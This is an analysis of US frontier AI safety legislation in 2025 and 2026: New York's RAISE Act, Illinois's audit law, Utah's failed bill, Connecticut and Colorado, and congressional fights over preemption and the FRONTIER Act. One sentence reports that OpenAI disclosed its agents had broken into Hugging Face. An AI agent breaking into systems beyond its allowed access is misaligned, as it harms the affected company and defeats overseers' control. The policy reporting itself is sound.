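State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. According to MultiState, which tracks state legislation, it would have prohibited developers from releasing models they themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also would have covered companies based on their spending on computing power,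 regardless of revenue.

New York's governor has an option that Newsom lacked when SB 1047 reached him. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that she can negotiate changes, called chapter amendments, with the sponsor and legislative leaders. She then signs the original bill, and the legislature passes the agreed changes the following year. This makes a veto less likely but lets the governor reopen any clause after both houses have voted.

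Hochul's first proposal replaced the whole bill with a near copy of SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors could not accept that and won back several provisions. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, instead of SB 53's 15 days, even if they only have good reason to believe one has occurred. Their safety plans must describe in detail how they "handle" risks, rather than how they "approach" them, as Hochul's draft had it.

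The sponsors also got a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will make rules, publish an annual report and charge developers fees to cover its costs. Fines for repeat violations rise to $3 million, three times SB 53's maximum, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). The office may be the most valuable of these gains because it can add detail to the law without a new bill.

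The sponsors lost the ban on unsafe releases and the threshold based on computing costs. The law now covers companies with revenue above $500 million, so a start-up that raises $2 billion from investors and trains a frontier model before selling anything would escape the main duties. So would many Chinese developers, which City & State New York says generally have lower revenue.

An early version of the RAISE Act apparently required outside audits too. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that negotiators "quietly stripped" them after heavy influence from industry. City & State does not list audits among the provisions the sponsors lost to Hochul, so they may have been removed earlier.

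Gounardes and Bores said that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions to defeat or weaken the bill. Their announcement names no company and gives no source for the figure, but Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also reports that the changes followed industry pressure. Neither account shows that lobbying changed Hochul's mind, and she may have wanted New York's rules to match California's anyway. Still, the text she chose gave the industry some of what it had won in California, including the higher revenue threshold, without having to contest each clause again.

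The sponsors credit no outside group in their announcement, so New York's coalition is harder to compare with California's. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. Enforcement starts on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

### From a liability shield to an audit law in Illinois

In April 2026, OpenAI backed Illinois bill SB 3444, while Anthropic opposed it and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. According to Fortune (2026), this protection would have applied even if a model had helped someone build a biological or nuclear weapon.

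OpenAI changed its position in May, when its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the state Senate that the company did not support the bill's liability shield, according to a report from the news site Transformer reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). That same week, both companies publicly supported a different bill, SB 315.

Illinois State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, sponsored SB 315. It uses California's definitions and $500 million revenue threshold, and New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither other state requires. Like California's SB 53, it stops local governments from making their own rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

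Edly-Allen had started with a stricter bill that would also have required child-protection plans for chatbots. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* that she switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in negotiations. Moore doesn't say whose red lines these were. Any on child protection were probably not Anthropic's, because Anthropic supported the House version of the stricter bill.

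### How did Illinois keep the audits that California dropped?

Illinois's audit clause survived even though it was no weaker than California's. Both called for audits of whether a developer was following its own safety plan. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, two years earlier than California's would have, and developers must publish redacted reports, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

Company support is the clearest difference between Illinois and California. OpenAI and Anthropic hired lobbyists in Illinois's capital and testified for SB 315 when it included mandatory audits. In California, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only after it no longer required audits, and OpenAI did not endorse it. The main trade associations opposed both bills. In Illinois they warned that the audits were impossible, but two of the companies that would have to undergo them disagreed.

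Speed also helped the Illinois bill pass. Edly-Allen put the text into an existing bill on 11 May, and the House gave it final approval on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). In California, opponents had about seven weeks between the hearing that added audits and the last major amendments. The Consumer Technology Association (2026), a trade group with more than 1,200 member companies, sent Edly-Allen its objections on 22 May, a day after the Senate passed her bill. It complained, fairly, that legislators were rushing through complicated rules at the end of the session.

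Edly-Allen also kept the clause by amending it. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, had said that nothing in the first version would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Later amendments specified who could carry out an audit, what it should cover and how to protect trade secrets. They also moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the bill created no civil liability (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). The state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI (apparently the Secure AI Project, one of the sponsors of SB 53) had all asked for changes.

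Curran then became a co-sponsor, as did the House Republican leader, Tony McCombie. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

These explanations overlap, because Anthropic helped to shape the amendments and the companies' support made a quick vote easier. It is also unclear what the companies would have done if the bill had created new liability. They accepted audits in a bill that expressly created no new liability, when the alternative under discussion in Illinois was a liability shield that had embarrassed OpenAI.

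### Can anyone carry out these audits?

Amy Bos of NetChoice made the fullest case against the audit requirement. Her testimony, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Bos, 2026), points out that the bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although no such standards exist for frontier AI safety and nobody certifies the auditors. A company could therefore face a penalty of up to $3 million for failing to get an audit that nobody is qualified to perform. Bos wanted the state to study whether audits were feasible before requiring them. The House committee heard her testimony on 26 May and approved the bill the same day by 12 votes to 0.

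The NYU centre replied that developers and auditors had until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement would encourage people to develop standards. This is plausible, since few firms would train AI auditors without customers, but the requirement could also create a market for cheap, undemanding audits. Vague safety plans make such audits easier. The centre quotes one developer's promise that it "may also solicit external expert input", which an auditor could never find broken because it allows the company to consult experts or not.

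Bos also attacked a definition of child-safety risk and a ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks. Neither appears in LegiScan's summary of the final bill, so she may have been objecting to an earlier draft or to the related House bill.

Jeremy Kudon leads the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies. He called audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers, but the $500 million revenue threshold exempts such firms. His better argument was that $500 million would soon not be much revenue for an AI company, so a fixed threshold would cover more companies every year. He also objected that audits violated the principle that three states should adopt the same framework. OpenAI shared that aim but evidently thought the laws were still similar enough.

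### Where were the Illinois unions?

Neither Moore nor Schweikert names a union among the supporters of SB 315. The Illinois AFL-CIO had other priorities that spring, including bills on pensions and on unemployment benefits for striking workers and for school staff during school holidays. Those bills failed, and in June the federation withheld its election endorsements because of "widespread frustration" (Szalinski, 2026, *AFL-CIO holding back endorsements over ‘widespread frustration’*).

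Illinois unions supported building AI infrastructure. A labour coalition that included the AFL-CIO called Pritzker's decision to pause tax credits for new data centres "shortsighted" and said the pause would send thousands of union jobs to neighbouring states. The safety bill passed the House with no votes against, so it does not seem to have needed union support, though unions may have backed it quietly.

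### Why did Utah's bill fail?

HB 286 would have applied to much the same companies as the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Its author, Representative Doug Fiefia, is a Republican and former sales manager at Google. The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to reach minors would also have needed a child-protection plan. The bill was stronger than SB 315 in one respect, because it would have let whistleblowers sue.

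A Utah House committee approved the bill without dissent. In a letter on 12 February 2026, the White House told the state Senate's Republican majority leader, Kirk Cullimore Jr., that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Unlike the objections of Curran in Illinois or Hochul in New York, this left Fiefia nothing to negotiate. The bill died in the Senate, and Broadband Breakfast credits the administration with helping to stop it. State senators may have had other objections, but a letter from their own party's White House probably made a difference.

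Hochul could use the same administration's hostility to regulation as a reason to sign. When she announced her agreement on the RAISE Act, she wrote that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI".

After his bill, HB 286, failed, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the June Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5 per cent. He later won the seat, so if he reintroduces the bill in 2027, he will do so as a member of the Senate, which stopped it. His primary win doesn't show that voters wanted HB 286, since many things affect how people vote in a primary.

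### Broader laws in Connecticut and Colorado

Connecticut's SB 5 and Colorado's 2024 AI Act deal mainly with how people and companies use AI, so they affect far more businesses than a frontier AI law does.

Connecticut's Senate passed SB 2 in 2025, but the bill collapsed after Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened a veto because he thought it could hamper innovation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. In 2026 legislators dropped the idea of one framework for all high-risk AI and put together a set of narrower rules in SB 5. The bill bars companion chatbots from sexually explicit exchanges with minors, according to the International Business Times UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026). It also requires employers to disclose certain AI tools and to tell the state's Labor Department when AI or other automation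 leads to a mass layoff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate*.

Connecticut's SB 5 imposes few requirements on frontier developers. The larger ones must set up an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns by January 2027, but they need not publish safety plans or test results, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation*. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 4 and the House by 131 to 17. Governor Ned Lamont signed it by 29 May, although CCIA had asked him to veto it. The Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) mentions children before AI regulation in its headline. By the time he signed, the legislature had largely dealt with his complaint about the previous bill, and a trade association could not easily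 persuade him to veto protections for teenagers.

Colorado's 2024 Act covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing. Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed it with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Technology companies, business groups and even some consumer advocates criticised it. In 2025 legislators failed to agree on changes and postponed the Act's start date from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and a federal court halted enforcement, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026).

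On 14 May Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces Colorado's 2024 AI Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The 2024 Act would have required employers that use software to screen job applicants to assess its impact and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The new law removes both duties, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). Instead, applicants will be told that the employer uses such software, get an explanation if they are rejected, and have limited rights to respond.

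The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that relays quotations from the local press, reports that the Colorado Technology Association found the new law "more workable" and that labour and consumer groups were more divided.

The Consumer Technology Association cited Colorado's rewrite of its law as a reason for Illinois to wait, saying that "implementation challenges" had emerged. But Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so nobody had seen how it worked in practice. The two-year delay mainly gave opponents time to renegotiate it. Illinois's audit clause faces the same risk because it does not apply until 2028.

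### Which features go with passage?

The table includes California's two bills for comparison. A dash means that reporting and official announcements do not identify a supporter.

| Bill | Party in control | Main supporters | Main opponents | What changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Democratic | AI safety groups, some unions, actors, women's and parents' groups | Trade associations, investors, OpenAI, Google, Meta | Legislators added audits and narrowed other duties | Vetoed, September 2024 |
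| California SB 53 | Democratic | AI safety, children's and labour groups, Anthropic | Trade associations | Lost audits; smaller fines | Signed, September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Democratic | – | Technology lobbyists, venture capitalists | Lost its ban on unsafe releases; kept 72-hour reports | Signed, December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Democratic | OpenAI, Anthropic, Secure AI, Transparency Coalition | NetChoice, CCIA, TechNet and other trade groups | Clearer audit rules; later deadline | Signed, July 2026 |
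| Utah HB 286 | Republican | Joseph Gordon-Levitt | White House | No major change reported | Died in the Senate, 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Democratic | – | CCIA | Narrower rules replaced the 2025 bill's single framework | Signed, May 2026 |
| Colorado AI Act | Democratic | – | xAI, technology and business groups | Lost impact assessments and the duty of care | Replaced, May 2026 |

All three frontier safety laws come from states where Democrats control the legislature and the governorship, but Republican legislators have also supported such rules. They voted for SB 315 in large numbers, and the Utah committee backed its bill unanimously. Utah is the only Republican-led state discussed here and also the only one where the White House is known to have singled out a frontier bill, so one cannot separate the effect of party control there from the effect of the letter.

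Governors influenced the outcome in every Democratic state. Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 and helped shape the next bill, Hochul rewrote New York's RAISE Act, and Lamont's veto threat in 2025 determined what Connecticut's legislature sent him in 2026. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act both passed their legislatures with bans on releasing unsafe models, but Newsom's veto blocked the first ban and Hochul's rewrite removed the second.

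In these cases, broader coalitions did not lead to stronger laws. SB 1047 failed despite wide support, while SB 315 apparently had a much narrower set of supporters and is the only one of these laws to require audits. Developer support matches the outcomes more closely, but this is hard to interpret because companies tend to endorse bills they find acceptable. The RAISE Act shows that sponsors can win stricter terms than California's despite industry lobbying.

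The table includes only five frontier bills, and the three that became law influenced one another. Hochul began with California's text, and Illinois legislators modelled theirs on both earlier laws. Jonathan Iwry, who studies AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told Schweikert that such modest standards might become "locked in as the long-term norm". If Newsom had vetoed SB 53, Hochul would have had no milder state law to copy, and the RAISE Act might have become a stronger law or been vetoed as well.

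## Why did the coalition hold against a ban on state AI laws, and where did it split?

In 2025, before any governor had signed a frontier AI law, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. Unions, consumer groups, AI safety organisations and state officials from both parties fought the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A year later, two members of the House proposed federal safety rules in return for a narrower limit on state AI laws, and the ban's opponents disagreed over the proposal.

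### The ten-year moratorium

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a moratorium on state AI laws at a hearing in May 2025, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. Republicans put the moratorium in their budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate under a procedure called reconciliation.

The AFL-CIO and 29 other labour organisations asked senators to remove the ban on state AI laws. They warned about surveillance of workers, firing by algorithm, automated wage-setting and deepfakes, according to the Transportation Trades Department's *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*. None of these is a catastrophic risk of the kind frontier laws cover. Construction unions and National Nurses United both signed, despite their differences over data centres, as did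 SAG-AFTRA, the musicians' federation, the film crews' union and the Writers Guild of America East. Only three labour organisations registered support for SB 53 that year.

In a letter quoted by StateScoop, state attorneys general objected that Congress's bill would remove state rules without replacing them, "leaving Americans entirely unprotected from the potential harms of AI". AI safety organisations, including Encode AI, also campaigned against the ban.

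Opposition from Republicans mattered most because their party controlled the Senate. According to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), some valued their own states' AI laws, and some disliked a clause that put popular grants for internet access at risk. The second group could have opposed the ban without any view on AI.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was concerned about both children and musicians. She first reached a deal with Cruz to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. States would have had to accept the moratorium to get a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the deal did nothing for children or consumers and called it "Section 230 on steroids", according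 to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Section 230 is the federal law that protects online platforms from much of the liability for what their users post.

On Monday 30 June Blackburn abandoned the deal. According to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*, she said its wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined Cantwell, the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Ed Markey in an amendment to delete the moratorium. The amendment passed shortly after four the next morning. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote against it.

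The margin exaggerates how unpopular the ban was among senators. Cruz himself voted to delete it, because his compromise had collapsed and he had nothing to gain from losing a vote. Some of his colleagues presumably voted the same way for the same reason, so the vote doesn't show how many senators would have accepted a five-year ban if Blackburn had stood by the deal.

Outside groups claimed much of the credit. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) describes a "massive coalition" whose members called their senators. Blackburn's explanation is better evidence of their influence, since it suggests she had consulted children's advocates or artists about the compromise, or at least heard from them. But the timing was unusually favourable. The budget bill passed the Senate only with Vice President JD Vance's tie-breaking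 vote, so Republican leaders could not risk offending many of their own members over a side issue. Cruz blamed the defeat on China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups". Newser points out that he omitted the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed him.

### Why it is easier to stop a ban than to pass a law

Opponents of the moratorium only had to prefer the existing situation, so they did not need to agree on what an AI law should say. A nurses' union could oppose the moratorium because it wanted limits on scheduling software, an actor because she wanted control of her voice, an AI safety organisation because it wanted developers to publish safety plans, and a Republican legislator because he thought Washington should leave his state alone. To write a bill together, these four would have had to agree on whom it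 covered, who would enforce it and which clauses to give up when the bill's opponents pushed back.

The ban's breadth also helped unite its opponents. A ban limited to laws on frontier developers would have threatened AI safety organisations but not the nurses or the actor. This one threatened nearly everyone with a state AI law to defend and offered them no federal protection in return. Blackburn's compromise, which she supported only briefly, was meant to exempt enough laws to satisfy some of the opponents.

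Blocking a law in Congress is easier than passing one, because a bill has to get through committees, both houses and the president, and its opponents need to stop it at only one of those stages. The coalition could therefore defeat the moratorium without having enough support to pass a frontier AI law of its own, and the 99 to 1 vote is weak evidence of how senators would have voted on one.

Not everyone who voted to delete the ban objected to preemption in principle. Blackburn said that states must stay free to protect people until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's online safety and privacy. She was willing to displace state laws if she got federal ones she liked, so a better offer was likely to divide the opposition.

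### The defence bill, the executive order and the White House framework

The next attempt had the same weakness as the first. In November 2025 Republican leaders considered adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. This time President Trump supported the effort, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). On 25 November, 36 attorneys general from both parties urged congressional leaders to reject a moratorium, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). Congress passed the defence bill without a moratorium.

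Trump then tried to act alone. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The broadband programme is worth $42.5 billion, but the threat covered only funds not needed for building networks.

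An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast reported that EPIC's Alan Butler made this point in an article four days later. The administration could only use the order to pay states to give up their laws, or to argue in court that existing federal law already overrode them. The Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, as xAI had already done, but Colorado replaced the law in May 2026.

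The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, took up a similar theory that July. It asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's was "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law. By the end of November 2026, after a year of effort, the administration had produced an order, a framework and a proposed statement, but had not secured a statute.

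In its framework, published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Schruers, the president of CCIA, welcomed the framework's urgency, Broadband Breakfast reports, while EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Crystal Weise of the AFL-CIO's technology institute told a panel in April that workers needed guardrails "at federal levels, at the state level and at local and municipal levels", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026). Chris Lewis, the head of Public Knowledge, spoke against giving up accountability for a single federal approach. The opponents of preemption were still united at this stage, as they had not yet seen a federal bill with strong safety rules.

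### Safety rules in exchange for preemption

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with two more members from each party, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, wanted one national framework. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted accountability for the most powerful systems. The bill would give each of them something that their own party's bill probably would not.

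The draft would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety plans and, every six months, to hire licensed independent auditors and give them full access to company records, staff and systems. The maximum fine would have been $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). California's SB 53 has the same maximum for each violation but no daily multiplier. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers and given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that runs voluntary tests of models, a legal basis and $300 million over three years.

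In return, states would have been barred for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people used AI. The audit and transparency requirements would have expired at the same time as the main limit on the states unless Congress renewed them.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" rather than preempted, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft made no such distinction. Her office argued more convincingly, in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), that a passive Justice Department would not have left the law unenforced, because state attorneys general could have chosen to receive the companies' non-public reports and enforce the federal rules themselves. States would still have lost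 the power to set the rules.

This was a serious offer to an AI safety organisation. The bill had a Republican author and required two audits a year, when California's legislature had just spent two years dropping audit requirements. It was less attractive to a union, because the draft included research on AI's effect on jobs but Weise and her colleagues wanted limits on employers, and those were coming from the states.

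### The letters against the June draft

AI safety organisations were among the first to reject the deal. ARI's Brad Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" and said that the draft turned a floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. His group had already launched an ad campaign in Massachusetts to press Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but did not think this justified taking power from the states. He told Roll Call that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

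More than 130 civil-society groups then asked congressional leaders to reject the draft. According to the Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, the progressive campaign group Demand Progress organised the letter, and the signatories included SEIU, Public Citizen, the Consumer Federation of America, Common Cause and the women's group UltraViolet Action. They argued that states had passed few regulatory laws and had deliberately kept them consistent, so Congress would freeze state action to prevent a patchwork "that has not materialized". Their argument is largely right for frontier laws, since New York and Illinois both borrowed from California's.

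Demand Progress described the danger less carefully. Its adviser Colin McGlynn said the bill would stop state laws against pornographic deepfakes, automated decisions about health and jobs, and chatbots that flirt with children. But many of those laws regulate the use of AI, which the draft expressly left to the states.

But the line between development and use is not always clear. Suppose a state requires companies to build chatbots that refuse to flirt with children. A legislator might call this a rule about a product for minors, while a company might tell a court that it dictates how developers train a model. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers warned Congress of this kind of lawsuit, writing that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", Broadband Breakfast reports. The signatories were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios'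 *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

State lawmakers have an interest in keeping their own powers, and many would probably have signed the letter whatever the federal rules were. But neither party in Congress could easily dismiss it as the work of its opponents. The Republicans who signed included Doug Fiefia, whose bill in Utah the White House had opposed.

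The draft also lacked firm support from the people it was meant to please. The White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and Trahan's work with a Republican put her at odds with House Democratic leaders, who were preparing their own AI agenda.

### How the FRONTIER Act changed the deal

Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft, which would otherwise have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the rules for frontier developers as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored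 the bill, cited the incident as a reason to pass it, according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan).

Under the new bill, large developers would need an audit every year instead of every six months. Those in the top tier would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. An auditor checks whether a company has followed its safety plan. The assessor would also judge whether the plan was good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. It would have access to the company's unredacted records at any time.

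An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. A company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The Secretary could thus overrule a developer's judgement about a dangerous model, a power that SB 53 does not contain and that California's coalition had failed to secure for the state after SB 1047.

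The limit on the states became narrower but permanent. It now covered only rules on catastrophic risk, and it exempted state laws protecting children and states' rules for their own purchases. Trahan's summary named the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, even though the bill would bar only "new" obligations.

The bill left out the draft's whistleblower protections. This may have resulted from splitting up the draft rather than from a concession to industry, since an earlier House bill on AI whistleblowers had gone to a different committee, which was responsible for the workforce. An engineer who saw a developer break the new federal rules would have had no protection under the bill itself. *A Right to Warn*, the employees' letter of June 2024, had called for almost the opposite order of priorities.

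### Who changed their minds?

Five days after introducing the bill, Trahan's office published *What They're Saying*, a release with praise from nine organisations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode AI's Nathan Calvin said it was "meaningfully better" than the June draft but that important issues remained, and Secure AI Now said much the same. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The release was headed "Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act", but several of the nine praised an improvement without promising to support the result.

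Most of the nine were policy institutes or AI safety groups, and none was a union, parents' group or women's group. Two had a particular interest in auditing. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, would have got the competitive market in verifiers that its chief executive had called for.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft but backed the narrower bill. Its lawyer Nicholas Garcia argued that frontier AI needed "real rules, not voluntary guardrails", according to *ICYMI* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The group could accept federal control of catastrophic risk because states would keep the privacy and consumer protection laws it cared about more.

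ARI was not persuaded. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that preemption would start at once, while the market for private assessors would take years to develop. The delay might matter little at first, since Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028. But if the federal system still weren't working by then, developers could avoid both the state audits and the federal assessments.

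Carson also disliked letting companies decide whether a dangerous model's benefits justified releasing it. A developer that expected its model to cure several diseases might accept a serious risk of catastrophe and honestly believe it had passed the bill's test. The Secretary of Commerce could intervene only if the danger was imminent.

In *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentator on the forum GreaterWrong also pointed out that nothing tied the preemption clause to the federal duties. If a company persuaded a court that compulsory safety reports violated its freedom of speech, the court might strike down the duties, but the ban on state rules would remain. The June draft had at least limited that danger to three years. The commentator thought one sentence could fix the problem.

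| Group | Main concern | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | AI safety and regulation | Opposed preemption | Welcomed changes, still objected to preemption |
| Alliance for Secure AI | AI safety | Praised its focus, opposed preemption | – |
| Encode AI | AI safety | – | Called it better, wanted more changes |
| Secure AI Now | AI safety | – | Called it the strongest federal frontier bill so far |
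| AVERI | Auditing of AI | – | Praised it, wanted state laws kept until federal rules were ready |
| Public Knowledge | Consumers and technology | Opposed | Supported |
| Public Citizen, Consumer Federation of America | Consumers | Opposed | – |
| SEIU | Labour | Opposed | – |
| 203 state lawmakers | States' powers | Opposed preemption | – |

A dash means that the letters, press releases and reporting described above record no position on that version.

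AI safety organisations disagreed among themselves about whether to take the deal. Encode and ARI had both signed the April letter that asked for a federal floor. By July, Encode's Calvin was describing the bill as a step in the right direction, while ARI's Carson was warning that it would tie the states' hands permanently. They disagreed partly about whether future Congresses could be trusted to update the law as AI advanced. If they would, a strong federal bill was worth more than the right to pass weaker state ones, but if Congress passed one law and then did nothing for a decade, the states were the only likely source of new rules.

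The FRONTIER Act offered unions nothing on their list of priorities, so even a small risk that a court would stretch it to cover workplace laws made it a bad bargain for them. The July bill took much less from them than the 2025 moratorium would have, but neither of Trahan's two announcements of support names a union. A narrow preemption clause may not win labour's support, but it could reduce the number of groups willing to put much work into fighting it.

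### Trahan's floor and her Republican partner

In September Jay Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, perhaps as part of a combined package. Some Democrats were impatient for a vote. Sam Liccardo, who represents part of Silicon Valley, said that Congress needed "to get Jay's legislation done", according to Saxena. He and 106 other House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

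After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan changed the terms to floor preemption in her summary of 19 November. According to a Politico report described by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones. Employees of the AI companies had warned in July about using AI this way.

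A federal floor would give the coalition most of what it had asked for since April, but it would also remove the main reason for a Republican or a trade association to support the bill. Obernolte had offered federal audits in return for one national standard. Under a floor, companies would get the audits and could still face stricter rules in California. He had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Schruers said that day that the industry was not seeking preemption "for its own sake" and that the question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not", Keith reports. A floor seems unlikely to provide that unless most states chose to stop at the federal minimum.

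Trahan's bill also has competition within her own party. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would set its own floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He and the Republican Nathaniel Moran have also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful systems.

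Democrats can pass a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules, through the House without Republican votes. In the Senate they will have 56 seats from January, four short of the 60 votes most bills need, and President Trump could veto any bill that passes. A floor would unite Trahan's allies, but she may have to choose a ceiling, which would bar stricter state rules, to get a bill that could become law.

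Fiefia suggested a possible settlement to the December panel, in which Washington would handle catastrophic risks, which cross state lines, and states would keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The FRONTIER Act as introduced comes close to that division, but it would override the core of the frontier bill that Fiefia plans to bring back in Utah. None of the three panellists predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. Trahan had not published the text of her new version by the end of November.

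## Did election money and public opinion change the balance?

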